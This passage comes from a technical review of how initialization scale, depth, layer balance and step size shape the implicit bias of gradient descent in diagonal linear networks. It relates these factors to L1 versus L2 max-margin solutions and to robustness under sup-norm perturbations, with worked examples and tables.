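Moroshko and colleagues prove that α^D and log(1/L) play the same roles for datasets with many points and for any depth D of at least 2. They measure progress by the loss because the time variable of gradient flow does not correspond directly to running time. For each α, they run gradient flow on the exponential loss until it reaches a chosen value L(α), which goes to zero as α grows. They then divide w by the smallest value of y(w·x) over the data points and ask which classifier the result approaches as α goes to infinity, assuming a limit exists.

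The answer depends on how fast log(1/L) grows compared with α^D:

| Growth of log(1/L) | Limiting classifier | Needs the stability condition |
|---|---|---|
| slower than α^D | L2 max-margin | no |
| α^D/log(1/L) tends to a constant μ > 0 | smallest Q penalty at scale μ | yes |
| faster than α^D | L1 max-margin | yes |

In the second row, the limit minimizes the regression penalty with μ in place of α^D, subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every training point. A large μ gives nearly the L2 solution, and a small μ nearly the L1 solution. μ measures the starting size relative to the size the weights have reached, because the smallest y(w·x) differs from log(1/L) by at most the logarithm of the number of training points.

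The third row describes where training usually ends at depth 2. For deeper networks, the stability condition often fails at that point, and training can end at a different sparse solution.

The proof for the first row uses a bound on the weights. At depth 2, no weight exceeds 2α² sinh(C log(1/L)/α²), where the constant C depends only on the data. As long as log(1/L) is small compared with α², every weight is too, so all features learn at nearly the same speed, as in a plain linear model.

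### Support vectors that change during training

The support vectors of a classifier are the training points with the smallest y(w·x). The stability condition requires that every point that is not a support vector of the limiting classifier has y(w·x) at least c times the smallest value, for some fixed c > 1, from early in training until the end. The condition must start to hold at a loss L for which log(1/L) grows more slowly than α^D.

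The sinh formula shows why the theorem needs this. With several training points, the depth-2 network has

w = 2α² sinh(Σ c_j y_j x_j),

where the sum runs over the training points. The coefficient c_j of a point is proportional to the integral of exp(−y_j(w·x_j)) over the training time so far. It follows that the gradient of the Q penalty is always a combination of the vectors y_j x_j with non-negative coefficients. This is one of the two optimality conditions for minimizing Q subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1. The other requires c_j to be zero for every point that is not a support vector.

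But the coefficients can only grow. If a point is close to the margin for a long stretch of training and later moves away, it keeps the coefficient it has built up. The stability condition rules this out. Before the early stage, a point accumulates at most order log(1/L)/α² at that stage, which vanishes as α grows. After that, its exponential is so much smaller than those of the support vectors that it adds only a term of order 1/α².

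Moroshko and colleagues prove that the condition holds for the linearized model on almost every dataset. If the condition fails for the network, the network must already have left the path of its linearization. The kernel regime therefore ends when log(1/L) is of order α^D either way, but if the condition fails, the theorem does not identify the classifier that comes next.

One of their datasets consists of the points (3, 1, 1), (2.7, 2, 1.5) and (4.5, 2.6, 0.5), all in the same class. The L2 max-margin classifier is proportional to the first point, its only support vector, and has a sup-norm margin of 2.2. The L1 max-margin classifier puts all its weight on the first feature. Its only support vector is the second point, and its sup-norm margin is 2.7. In simulations at depth 2, Moroshko and colleagues found that the condition holds only for μ above about 0.04. Even from very large α, the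 trajectory followed the Q-minimizing classifiers only part of the way. Trajectories with larger α followed them slightly further, but they left open whether an enormous α would make the trajectory follow them to the end.

For this dataset, the sinh formula implies that none would. While the first point is the only support vector, w is proportional to sinh(c·(3, 1, 1)), where c is the coefficient of that point. The second point also reaches the margin when c reaches 0.66, at μ = 0.042, which agrees with the simulated value. Below μ = 0.0015, the minimizer of Q has only the second point as a support vector, so the coefficient of the first would have to be zero, but it has already reached 0.66 and cannot fall.

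The deviation does not reduce robustness in this case, because the leftover coefficient favours the first feature, where the L1 solution puts all its weight. At μ = 0.001, the formula gives the trained network a sup-norm margin of about 2.59 in the limit of large α, compared with 2.51 for the minimizer of Q. At depth 2, a leftover coefficient also loses its influence eventually, because the coefficients of the final support vectors grow without bound. But it takes extremely long, since they grow only like the logarithm of log(1/L)/α².

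### Simulations with three points in three dimensions

Moroshko and colleagues ran these simulations on tiny datasets so that they could draw the direction of w as a point on a sphere. Ordinary gradient descent would become very slow at the losses they needed, so they divided each gradient by the current loss. They kept the step size below 10⁻³ so that the path stayed close to that of gradient flow.

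Their simplest dataset has the points (0.3, 1.5, 1), (1.5, 3, 1) and (1, 2.5, 1), again all in one class. The L2 and L1 solutions both have the first point as their only support vector, and the stability condition holds throughout. With α = 100 or 10,000, the trajectory started at the average of the data points, moved to the L2 solution, and then followed the minimizers of Q to the L1 solution. With smaller α, it moved more directly to the L1 solution without passing through the L2 solution.

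They report directions and losses but no robustness. The sup-norm margins follow from the coordinates of the points:

| Stage | Sup-norm margin | Loss needed at α = 1 | Loss needed at α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the data | 1.12 | start of training | start of training |
| L2 max-margin classifier | 1.193 | not reached exactly | not reached exactly |
| Minimizer of Q at μ = 0.5 | 1.197 | about 0.14 | about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ |
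| Minimizer of Q at μ = 0.001 | 1.44 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ | about 10⁻⁴ ³⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ |
| L1 max-margin classifier | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The losses are calculated from L = exp(−α²/μ), which is exact only in the limit of large α. Moroshko and colleagues take μ = 0.5 as the point where the network has just left the kernel regime, and μ = 0.001 as close to the L1 limit. At α = 100, training to a loss of 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ therefore raises the sup-norm margin only from 1.193 to 1.197. Even at α = 1, which they call a reasonable scale, getting near the L1 solution requires a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

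The theorems concern very large α, but the simulations suggest that the same scaling applies to small α. On this dataset, log(1/L) at the point where the L1 norm came within 5% of its minimum was proportional to α² over the whole range tested, including α far below 1.

In another dataset, with the points (0.5, 1, 1), (1, 1.5, 1) and (1.5, 2, 0.5), the L1 max-margin classifier is not unique, and the solution reached depends on α even after unlimited training. Large α led to the L1 solution with the smallest L2 norm, and small α to the one with the largest. All of these solutions have a sup-norm margin of 1 on the training set, so the choice between them affects robustness to Euclidean perturbations but not to sup-norm ones.

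On the same dataset, a small α takes effect early in training. With α = 100, the direction got close to the L1 solutions only once log(1/L) reached 10⁸. With α = 0.001, it was already close when training had barely begun to reduce the loss, at log(1/L) = 0.1 (a loss of about 0.9).

### What longer training can achieve

Gradient flow drives the loss to zero from any positive α, although the loss is not convex in the parameters. Moroshko and colleagues prove that after time t

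L(t) ≤ 1/(1 + 2D²α^(2D−2)γ₂²t),

where γ₂ is the Euclidean margin of the L2 max-margin classifier. The proof combines two facts. Each predictor weight always moves at least 2D²α^(2D−2) times as fast as a plain weight would, and the length of the loss gradient is at least γ₂L.

The loss does not decay much faster than this bound. Lyu and Li show that it falls like 1/(t log t) for a model of degree 2, such as a depth-2 network. The margin depends on log(1/L), which therefore grows only like log t. In the running example, dividing α by 10 improves the sup-norm margin as much as multiplying log(1/L) by 100, which requires increasing the training time from t to roughly t^100.

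With α = 1, the example takes about 42 units of gradient-flow time to reach a loss of 10⁻³ and more than 10²⁹⁶ units to reach 10⁻³⁰⁰. Reducing α to 0.1 or 0.01 increases the time to reach 10⁻³ only to about 46 units, but raises the margin at that loss from 0.21 to 0.85 or 0.996, respectively. At losses that ordinary training reaches, α therefore largely determines how robust the network is, and training longer does little to make up for a large α.

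A learning rate that grows as the loss falls can push the loss much lower. Lyu and Li used one to train convolutional networks on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, and reached losses below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ after 9,000 epochs. The normalized margin rose much faster than with a constant learning rate, and the networks were more robust to Euclidean perturbations of both training and test images. If the running example reached a loss of 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, its sup-norm margin would be 0.93 for α = 1 but only 0.28 for α = 10, so α would still matter at this loss.

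Weight decay has a larger effect, because it reduces the effective starting size during training, as it does in regression. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, add the penalty (λ/2)‖u‖₂² to the loss and study large α with small λ. They prove that the network behaves like its linearization until a time of about log(α)/λ and then switches sharply to solving the max-margin problem in its own parameters. In a depth-2 diagonal network, this switch moves the network from the L2 solution towards the L1 solution. For α = 10 and λ = 10⁻⁴, it would come at a time of about 23,000.

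In the running example at depth 2, weight decay reduces to the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₁, so the minimum has all its weight on the strong feature and a loss of λ/2. With λ = 10⁻⁴, the network attains the best possible sup-norm margin at a loss of 5 × 10⁻⁵, regardless of α. Without weight decay, it would reach this margin only in the limit of zero loss.

Lyu and colleagues measured test accuracy rather than robustness, and found that the switch could raise or lower it. On data that a classifier with three nonzero weights can separate, test accuracy jumped long after the network had fitted the training set. On data with a large Euclidean margin, accuracy was perfect at first and then dropped suddenly, a pattern they call misgrokking. In that case, the L1 solution would still have the larger sup-norm margin on the training points, but it would misclassify more new points even without perturbation.

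## What greater depth changes

Depth affects robustness in two ways. A deeper network gets close to the L1 solution with a larger initialization scale α or less training than a shallower one. In classification, depth also changes which solutions training can end at, and some of these are less robust than the L1 max-margin classifier.

### Weights that grow faster than exponentially

At depth 2, each parameter grows at a rate proportional to its own size. At greater depth, gradient flow gives

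du₊/dt = D u₊^(D−1) ∘ g,

du₋/dt = −D u₋^(D−1) ∘ g,

where g = −∇L(w). The relative growth rate of a parameter is now proportional to its size raised to the power D − 2, so it rises as the parameter grows. If g stayed constant, the parameter would become infinite after a finite time.

These equations have an exact solution, because the derivative of u₊^(−(D−2)) is −D(D−2)g. If G is the integral of g over the training time so far, then

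u₊^(−(D−2)) = α^(−(D−2)) − D(D−2)G,

and the same holds for u₋ with a plus sign. Solving for both and subtracting their D-th powers gives

w = α^D h(z), with h(z) = (1 − z)^(−D/(D−2)) − (1 + z)^(−D/(D−2)),

where z = D(D−2)α^(D−2)G and h acts coordinate by coordinate. Woodworth and colleagues derive this formula for regression and Moroshko and colleagues for classification. With a single training point x labeled +1, G is a multiple of x, so

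w_i = α^D[(1 − θx_i)^(−D/(D−2)) − (1 + θx_i)^(−D/(D−2))],

where the number θ starts at zero and grows during training.

θ stays below 1, whereas the corresponding number s at depth 2 can grow without limit. In the running example, x = (1, 0.1, ..., 0.1), the weight on the strong feature goes to infinity as θ approaches 1, while z for each weak feature approaches only 0.1. At depth 3, the weight on a weak feature therefore never exceeds 0.62α³. At depth 2, the weak weights keep growing, though more slowly than the strong one.

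To find the margin at a given loss, we solve w·x = log(1/L) for θ. At L = 10⁻³, the sup-norm margins are:

| α^D | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | 0.996 | 0.9992 | 0.9997 |

The table compares networks with the same α^D, which sets the scale of the predictor weights. If we instead fix α below 1, depth helps more, because α^D is smaller in the deeper network. With α = 0.1, the margin rises from 0.85 at depth 2 to 0.99 at depth 3. If α is above 1, a deeper network has a larger α^D and stays in the kernel regime until the loss reaches a lower value.

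### From an exponential to a polynomial cost

The advantage of depth is largest when several features are almost equally good. In regression, gradient flow at depth D minimizes a Q penalty whose derivative with respect to w_i is the inverse function of h, evaluated at w_i/α^D. When |w_i| is much larger than α^D, this derivative is approximately

sign(w_i)(1 − (α^D/|w_i|)^(1−2/D)),

and integrating it gives

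Q(w) ≈ ‖w‖₁ − (D/2) α^(D−2) Σ |w_i|^(2/D).

At depth 2, the difference between the penalty and the L1 norm shrinks only like 1/log(1/α²) as α decreases. At depth D > 2, it shrinks like α^(D−2). Bringing the penalty within a relative tolerance τ of the L1 norm therefore requires an α^D of order exp(−1/τ) at depth 2, τ³ at depth 3 and τ^1.25 at depth 10. For τ = 0.05, ignoring constants, these are about 2 × 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁴ and 0.02.

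The correction has a negative sign, so for a given L1 norm it favours spreading the weight over more features. At every depth, the solution is denser than the L1 solution and approaches it as α shrinks.

In the earlier variant of the running example, where weak features have value 0.9, halving the excess L1 norm required an α of about 10⁻¹⁰ at depth 2. The formula gives an α of about 0.02 at depth 3 and about 0.45 at depth 10. The requirement on α^D also relaxes, from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁵ and then to 3 × 10⁻⁴.

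Woodworth and colleagues repeated their sparse regression experiment with deeper networks and recorded the largest α^D at which the networks still recovered the true weights. They report near-optimal recovery at reasonable initialization scales once the depth exceeds 2, and further gains at greater depths.

In classification, α^D/log(1/L) replaces α^D, where L is the training loss. Moroshko and colleagues conclude that to get within τ of the L1 limit, log(1/L) must be α² times an exponential in 1/τ at depth 2, but only α^D times a polynomial in 1/τ at greater depth.

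Simulations at depths 2, 3 and 10 tested this with α^D set to 0.1 and to 1. They used the simplest dataset from the depth-2 simulations, which was chosen because all three depths have the same rich limit on it. The excess L1 norm fell faster with smaller initialization and with greater depth. The log(1/L) needed to come within 5% of the smallest L1 norm was proportional to α^D at the greater depths too, and the constant of proportionality was smaller for deeper networks.

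The constants follow from the formula for w because (0.3, 1.5, 1) is the only support vector throughout. When the L1 norm of w is within 5% of its minimum, the sup-norm margin is at least 1.43, compared with a maximum of 1.5.

| Depth | log(1/L) needed | Loss needed at α^D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 α² | about 10⁻²³⁹ |
| 3 | 99 α³ | about 10⁻⁴³ |
| 10 | 39 α¹⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁷ |

These values are exact only for large α. Even at depth 10, the required loss is far below what ordinary training achieves, so a network initialized at a moderate scale does not reach the L1 solution at any of these depths.

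Moroshko and colleagues also tracked the tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the network's outputs on different training points. This matrix stays almost constant in the kernel regime. They report that networks leave this regime at a higher loss when they are deeper or have a smaller initialization scale.

### The delay at the start of training

A small α delays the start of training, and the delay depends strongly on depth. Suppose the gradient component of a feature stays at a constant value c while all weights are still small. From the solution for u₊, the feature's weight becomes large after a time of about

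1/(D(D−2) c α^(D−2)).

The delay at depth 2 is only log(1/α)/(2c). For α = 0.01 and c = 1, the delay is about 2.3 at depth 2, 33 at depth 3, and 10¹⁴ at depth 10. Reducing α from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰ makes the delay five times as long at depth 2 but 10⁸ times as long at depth 3.

For a fixed α below 1, the delay therefore grows roughly exponentially with depth. Moroshko and colleagues warn of this and cite Ohad Shamir, who showed in 2019 that leaving the region around the starting point can take time exponential in the depth. The delay arises because α^(D−2) is tiny, and we can avoid it by choosing a larger α for a deeper network. With α^D fixed at 0.01, the delay for c = 1 is about 1.2 at depth 2, 1.5 at depth 3 and 0.5 at depth 10.

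Greater depth does not reduce the training time needed to approach the L1 limit, at least when closeness is measured by how well the penalty approximates the L1 norm. At depths above 2, a tolerance of τ requires α^(D−2) of order τ, which gives a delay of order 1/τ. At depth 2, it requires log(1/α) of order 1/τ, so the delay is also of order 1/τ. However, at greater depth the starting size no longer needs to be exponentially small.

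### Regression still leads to an L1 solution

One might expect a deeper network to favour even sparser solutions than those with the smallest L1 norm. Each weight w_i is produced by two parameters, and the sum of their squares is smallest when one has absolute value |w_i|^(1/D) and the other is zero. That smallest sum is |w_i|^(2/D), so penalizing ‖u‖₂² amounts to penalizing the sum of |w_i|^(2/D) over all weights. This total, raised to the power D/2, is the L(2/D) quasi-norm of w. When the depth D is above 2, the quasi-norm is not convex, and it favours a few large weights more strongly than the L1 norm does.

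But gradient flow in regression does not minimize this penalty. Woodworth and colleagues prove that when all parameters start at the same value and training reaches zero error, the solution approaches the fit with the smallest L1 norm as α goes to zero, at every depth of at least 2. They call this surprising because weight decay would favor the fit with the smallest L(2/D) quasi-norm instead.

*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* extends the result to unequal starts. It assumes that each feature has a unique smallest layer weight at the start, so it does not cover the equal layers of Woodworth and colleagues. In the limit of a vanishing start, the network minimizes a modified L1 norm,

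Σ (t_i⁺ w_i⁺ + t_i⁻ w_i⁻),

where w_i⁺ and w_i⁻ are the positive and negative parts of w_i. The coefficients t_i⁺ and t_i⁻ are the distances that feature i must cover to escape from zero upwards or downwards, and they depend only on the relative sizes of its starting weights.

The proof shows that training alternates between long selection phases and short learning phases. A selection phase follows the earlier distance-speed argument, with the current residuals setting the speeds, and ends when one inactive feature becomes active. In the learning phase, the active features minimize the squared error together. None of them can change sign, because its weight would have to shrink back through its tiny starting size, which at depth 3 takes time of order 1/α. The remaining features then continue from where they stopped, and the cycle repeats until the fit is exact.

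The paper illustrates the effect of the coefficients with two data points that have four features each. The smallest-L1 fit uses features 3 and 4 and has an L1 norm of 1.63. Halving the coefficient of feature 1 moves the solution to features 1 and 4, with an L1 norm of 1.71. This reduces robustness on the training set by about 5%.

The loss can be much larger in deep networks. If every layer starts with the same weights, with feature i at αs_i, the solution for u₊ shows that feature i's distance is proportional to s_i^(−(D−2)). At depth 2 this exponent is zero, consistent with the earlier result that unequal starts do not affect the L1 limit. A feature that starts at half the size has twice the coefficient at depth 3 and 256 times at depth 10. The solution's L1 norm is at most the minimum L1 norm times the ratio of the largest coefficient to the smallest.

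In the running example, a weak feature must start ten times as large as the strong one to escape first at depth 3, but only about 33% larger at depth 10. If it does escape first, then as the initialization shrinks to zero, the network fits a regression target of 1 by putting a weight of 10 on that feature alone. Its worst error under a sup-norm perturbation of radius 0.1 is then 1.0, compared with 0.1 for the smallest-L1 fit and 0.55 for the smallest-L2 fit. Starting one weak feature larger therefore makes the network less robust than it would be in the kernel regime.

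### Classification has a different late limit

In classification, the L(2/D) quasi-norm does appear. The late limit in Lyu and Li's theorem is a KKT point of minimizing ‖u‖₂ under the margin constraints, which means it meets the first-order conditions for optimality. At depth D, this problem is equivalent to minimizing the L(2/D) quasi-norm of w under the same constraints. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, found the same penalty on the Fourier coefficients of w for linear convolutional networks. They already described the limit as a stationary point of the problem rather than its minimum.

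The formula for w shows why regression and classification differ. With several training points, z is a combination of the vectors y_j x_j, and every entry of z must stay between −1 and 1. When a feature's weight is large, its entry of z is close to 1 or −1, with a gap of order α^(D−2).

In regression the residuals can have either sign, so the coefficients of some points can rise while those of others fall. This allows other features to keep moving towards escape while the first feature to grow stays near its limit. In classification with the exponential loss, the coefficients never decrease. If the first feature to grow has the same sign as the label on every training point, any further increase in a coefficient moves that feature closer to its limit. Other features can then move only a little further, and with a small α they may never escape.

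The L1 limit that Moroshko and colleagues prove for every depth is consistent with this because it requires the stability condition. They point out that the condition holds only if the L1 max-margin classifier is also a KKT point of the L(2/D) problem. On many datasets it is not a KKT point, so the condition fails.

### A sparser classifier can be less robust

The following example is not from the literature and can be solved by hand. It has two training points, (1, 0, a) and (0, 1, a), both labeled +1, with a = 0.45. Each point has its own strong feature, and both share a weaker one. A classifier can use the two strong features or only the shared one.

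| Classifier | Weights | Sum of \|w_i\|^(2/3) | L1 norm | Sup-norm margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 max-margin | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| L2 max-margin | (0.71, 0.71, 0.64) | 2.34 | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| L(2/3) minimum | (0, 0, 2.22) | 1.70 | 2.22 | 0.45 |

At depth 3, the global minimum of the L(2/3) problem is the sparsest of the three classifiers and the least robust. The effect of a sup-norm attack depends on the total absolute size of the weights, while the L(2/3) quasi-norm depends more on how many weights are nonzero.

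The difference grows with the number of points. Take k points, each with a private feature of value 1 and a shared feature of value a. Using the private features requires an L1 norm of k, and using the shared feature requires 1/a, so the L1 solution uses the private features when a is below 1/k. The sum of |w_i|^(2/D) is k for the private features and a^(−2/D) for the shared feature, so the L(2/D) minimum uses the shared feature when a is above k^(−D/2). When a is between k^(−D/2) and 1/k, the L(2/D) minimum has a sup-norm margin of a, while the best possible margin is 1/k. For k = 100, a = 0.002 and depth 3, the margin is 0.002 instead of 0.01. The L2 max-margin classifier reaches 0.00998, so it is about five times as robust as the L(2/3) minimum.

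As a approaches k^(−D/2), the L(2/D) minimum becomes less robust than the L1 solution by a factor of up to k^(D/2−1). No dataset of k points can exceed this factor. To see why, let w be the L(2/D) minimum and v an L1 max-margin classifier with at most k nonzero weights, which always exists. Then

‖w‖₁ ≤ ‖w‖_(2/D) ≤ ‖v‖_(2/D) ≤ k^(D/2−1) ‖v‖₁.

The first inequality holds because the quasi-norm is never smaller than the L1 norm, the second because w minimizes the quasi-norm, and the third by Hölder's inequality.

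But gradient flow from an equal start does not converge to the L(2/D) minimum in this example. At the start, every training point has the same residual. The gradient component is 1/k for each private feature and a for the shared one, so when a is below 1/k, the private weights outgrow their initial scale first. By symmetry, all points have the same coefficient throughout training, so the entry of z for the shared feature is always ka times the entry for a private one. The private weights grow without limit, while the shared weight stays below α^D h(ka).

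Training therefore ends at the L1 solution from an equal initialization of any size, and goes there directly if the initialization is small. With two points, a = 0.45, α^D = 0.01 and L = 10⁻³, the sup-norm margin is 0.490 at depth 2 and 0.496 at depth 3. The deeper network is more robust in this example, although the global minimum of its late-limit problem is less robust.

This outcome depends on the features starting at equal size. The shared feature dominates if it starts more than 11% larger than the private ones at depth 3, or more than 1.3% larger at depth 10. When it does, the network ends with a margin of 0.45.

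### When training ends at a poor KKT point

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) ask in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* when the KKT point that gradient flow reaches is also the best solution. Their depth-2 example has a single data point, (1, 2), and a network whose weights for the second feature start at exactly zero. Those weights stay at zero, so the trained network uses only the first, weaker feature and has a sup-norm margin of 1 instead of 2. With other data the gap can be arbitrarily large.

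They also prove that, at depth 2, if no hidden unit has zero incoming weights in the limit, the KKT point is a global optimum and the classifier is the L1 max-margin classifier. They argue that this condition often holds in practice, but it fails in a diagonal network whenever the final classifier is sparse, because each hidden unit passes on a single feature. In those cases, the depth-2 guarantee comes from the mirror flow theorem described earlier, which applies when all parameters start at a positive α.

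At depth 3 and above, nonzero weights no longer guarantee even a local optimum. For the data point (1, 1) and an equal start, symmetry keeps the two weights equal throughout training. Vardi and colleagues show that the resulting solution is not a local optimum, because shifting a little weight from one feature to the other reduces the parameter norm without changing the score. This does not reduce robustness here, since every split of the weight between the two features has the same L1 norm.

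A weaker guarantee still holds at every depth. Each layer has the smallest possible L2 norm given the other layers, so any improvement must change at least two layers at once. This doesn't rule out poor classifiers. If every layer has a zero weight for some feature, changing that weight in only one layer has no effect on the output, however useful the feature is. Vardi and colleagues note that most of their counterexamples, including those for diagonal networks, use specific starting points, and they do not estimate how likely a random start is to lead to such a solution.

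In simulations, depth-3 networks did end at different solutions. Moroshko and colleagues trained them on two small datasets where the stability condition fails. With a large α, the trajectory started as it does at depth 2, but later left the path of the Q-minimizing classifiers and turned towards the L(2/3) solution instead of continuing to the L1 solution. On one of the datasets, a small α led to a local minimum that uses a single feature.

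Moroshko and colleagues also tried two datasets with ten features. The first had ten points with random coordinates between 0 and 1. For this dataset, they found many local minima of the L(2/3) problem, and the one that training reached depended on α. With a large α, training ended close to the L1 solution. The second dataset had four points, each with a first coordinate of 1 and small random values elsewhere. Its L1 and L(2/3) solutions coincide, and training from a large α reached that shared solution. They suggest that the network tends to find the global solution on sparse data, but two datasets are little evidence for a general rule.

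A second constructed example shows how a small α can reduce robustness at depth 3. The points (1, 0.2) and (0.3, 1) are both labeled +1. The L1 and L2 max-margin classifiers are the same here, with weights of about 0.85 and 0.74 on the two features and a sup-norm margin of 0.63. The first feature alone also separates the points, but with a sup-norm margin of only 0.30.

The first feature has the larger average value, 0.65 compared with 0.60, so it escapes first. With α = 0.01, its weight reaches 1 when its entry of z is 0.99, and the entry for the second feature is then about 0.91. Any further increase in the coefficients raises the second entry by at most 1/0.3 times as much as the first. The first entry can rise by at most 0.01 more, so the second cannot exceed about 0.95. The weight on the second feature therefore stays below 0.01 while the weight on the first grows without limit, so the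 sup-norm margin tends to 0.30.

With α = 0.1, the first entry of z is about ten times as far below its upper limit when the first weight reaches 1 as it is with α = 0.01. Numerical integration of the equations shows that the second feature then escapes too, and the margin tends to 0.63. At depth 3, reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore halves the final margin on this dataset. At depth 2, the margin tends to 0.63 for every positive α, because the entries of the corresponding vector have no upper limit. So at depths above 2, a smaller α can lead to a less robust classifier, even when all parameters start equal.

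## How layer balance, step size, noise and the optimizer alter the outcome

The results so far apply to gradient flow in networks whose layers all start with the same weights. In practice, layers can start at different sizes, steps are finite, and mini-batches add noise. These three differences mostly act like a change in the initialization scale α, so the earlier formulas also give their effect on robustness. The optimizer is also often not gradient descent. Adam, which rescales every parameter's step, changes the implicit bias itself and can make a diagonal network less robust than a plain linear classifier trained by gradient descent.

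### Layers that start at different sizes

Take a depth-2 network with separate layers, w = u₊∘v₊ − u₋∘v₋. Let every entry of u₊ and u₋ start at a, and every entry of v₊ and v₋ at b, so that w still starts at zero. With g = −∇L(w), gradient flow gives

du₊/dt = v₊ ∘ g and dv₊/dt = u₊ ∘ g.

The derivative of u₊² − v₊² is 2u₊v₊g − 2u₊v₊g = 0, so the difference between the squared layer weights keeps its starting value a² − b² throughout training. The sum u₊ + v₊ grows exponentially with G, the integral of g over the training time so far, while u₊ − v₊ shrinks at the same rate. Solving for the products gives

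w = (a² + b²) sinh(2G).

With equal layers, the factor in front is 2α², so layers that start at a and b reach the same solution as equal layers with α² = (a² + b²)/2. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* derives the regression penalty for this initialization, which is the depth-2 Q penalty with this value of α².

That paper describes the start by its scale, the product ab, and its shape, s = (b − a)/(b + a). The shape is 0 for equal layers and approaches 1 or −1 when one layer dominates. In these terms,

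a² + b² = 2ab(1 + s²)/(1 − s²),

which can be large even when ab is small. An unbalanced start can therefore stay in the kernel regime although the product of its layers is tiny.

In the running example, layers that both start at 0.1 have the same initial product, 0.01, as layers that start at 1 and 0.01. In regression with target 1, the equal layers reach a solution with an L1 norm of 1.84, while the unequal layers reach one with an L1 norm of 5.41, close to the smallest-L2 solution's 5.5. In classification at a loss of 10⁻³, the sup-norm margin is 0.85 for the equal layers and 0.25 for the unequal ones. Almost all the learning in the unequal network happens in the small layer. Its speed depends on the large layer, which barely changes, so each weight grows as it would in a plain linear model.

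Imbalance causes this damage only by making one layer large. If one layer starts at 0.01 and the other at zero, the layers are as imbalanced as possible, but a² + b² is only 0.0001, so the network is well within the rich regime.

Azulay and colleagues simulated regression with 1,000 features, 100 samples and five nonzero target weights. When the product was held fixed and the shape approached 1, the error on new data rose towards that of the kernel regime, even at very small scales. They recommend balanced initialization and note that Xavier initialization, a standard method, is roughly balanced. They did not measure robustness, but the gain in sup-norm robustness on the training set follows from the formula.

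### Layers that learn at different rates

Unequal learning rates have a similar effect. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solve the training of a linear network with a single hidden neuron, whose score is a(w·x) for a trained number a and a trained vector w. If a and w have learning rates η_a and η_w, training conserves η_w a² − η_a‖w‖². They find that rapid feature learning in linear networks requires a balanced start, where this quantity is zero and both layers learn at similar speeds, but that in nonlinear networks an imbalance that makes earlier layers learn faster can speed it up.

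Their model is not diagonal, but the same calculation works for a diagonal network. If the first layer has learning rate η_u and the second η_v, rescaling the parameters shows that a² + b² becomes

a²√(η_v/η_u) + b²√(η_u/η_v).

For equal layers, a hundredfold difference in learning rates turns 2α² into 10.1α², which has the same effect as multiplying α by about 2.2. For unequal layers, a difference in rates can compensate for the imbalance. The expression is smallest, at 2ab, when each layer's rate is proportional to the square of its starting size. With layers at 1 and 0.01, the first layer would need a rate 10,000 times that of the second, and the network would then reach the same solution as equal layers at 0.1.

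### Finite steps shrink the effective start

At depth 2 with shared layers, a gradient descent step of size η multiplies each entry of u₊ by 1 + 2ηg_i and the matching entry of u₋ by 1 − 2ηg_i. The product of the two entries therefore changes by the factor

(1 + 2ηg_i)(1 − 2ηg_i) = 1 − 4η²g_i².

Under gradient flow, this product stays at α². With a finite step size, it falls at every step as long as η|g_i| is below ½, whatever the sign of g_i. To leading order, feature i ends up with the weight it would have had from a smaller initialization.

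The same is true at greater depth. When g is constant, gradient flow changes u₊^(−(D−2)) at a constant rate. This power is a convex function of u₊, so a finite step always leaves it above its tangent-line approximation, and a larger value corresponds to a smaller starting weight. At depth 2, the same argument applies with −log u₊ in place of the power.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, prove an exact version of this idea for regression at any depth D ≥ 2. They treat gradient descent as mirror descent with a small error at each step. If the step sizes stay below a bound that depends on the data and the current weights, the parameters converge to an exact fit that minimizes the same kind of penalty as under gradient flow, but with a perturbed initialization. The perturbation κ_i changes α² to α²exp(κ_i) at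 depth 2 and α^(−(D−2)) to α^(−(D−2)) + κ_i at greater depth, with separate values for u₊ and u₋. The signs of the error terms confirm that every effective starting weight shrinks.

They bound the length of the vector κ by

½D⁴ ‖X‖² B^(1−2/D) Δ η_max.

Here ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of the data matrix, B bounds the sum of the squared parameters during training, Δ is the Bregman divergence between an exact fit and the initialization, and η_max is the largest step size. The perturbation is therefore at most proportional to the step size. Earlier work using standard discretization bounds needed exponentially small steps or allowed exponentially large errors. But at a fixed step size, the bound gets weaker as the initialization shrinks, because Δ goes to infinity as α goes to zero, and as depth grows, because of the factor D⁴. Experiments by Bartolomaeus and Rauhut indicate that their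 condition on the step size is stricter than necessary.

### Large steps can still make the solution denser

The starting value shrinks in every coordinate, but it shrinks most for the features that correlate most with the residuals, because the shrinkage grows with the square of g_i. The weights on these features then have further to grow, which gives the others more time to grow. A smaller start therefore may not lead to a smaller L1 norm.

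Gradient descent on the running example, with α = 0.1 and target 1, ends at the following solutions:

| Step size | Weight on the strong feature | Weight on each weak feature | L1 norm of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 0.907 | 0.0093 | 1.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.889 | 0.0111 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.872 | 0.0128 | 2.16 |

At a step size of 0.25, the product of the strong feature's two parameters falls from 0.01 to 0.003, while the product for each weak feature falls by only about 1%. The L1 norm and the worst error under a sup-norm attack of any radius both rise by about 8%. Training becomes unstable at a step size of about 0.56, so the last row shows close to the largest effect the step size can have here.

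Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency for sparse regression at depth 2 in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*. Large steps can make it harder for full-batch gradient descent to recover a sparse solution, and the effect is strongest just below the step size at which training diverges.

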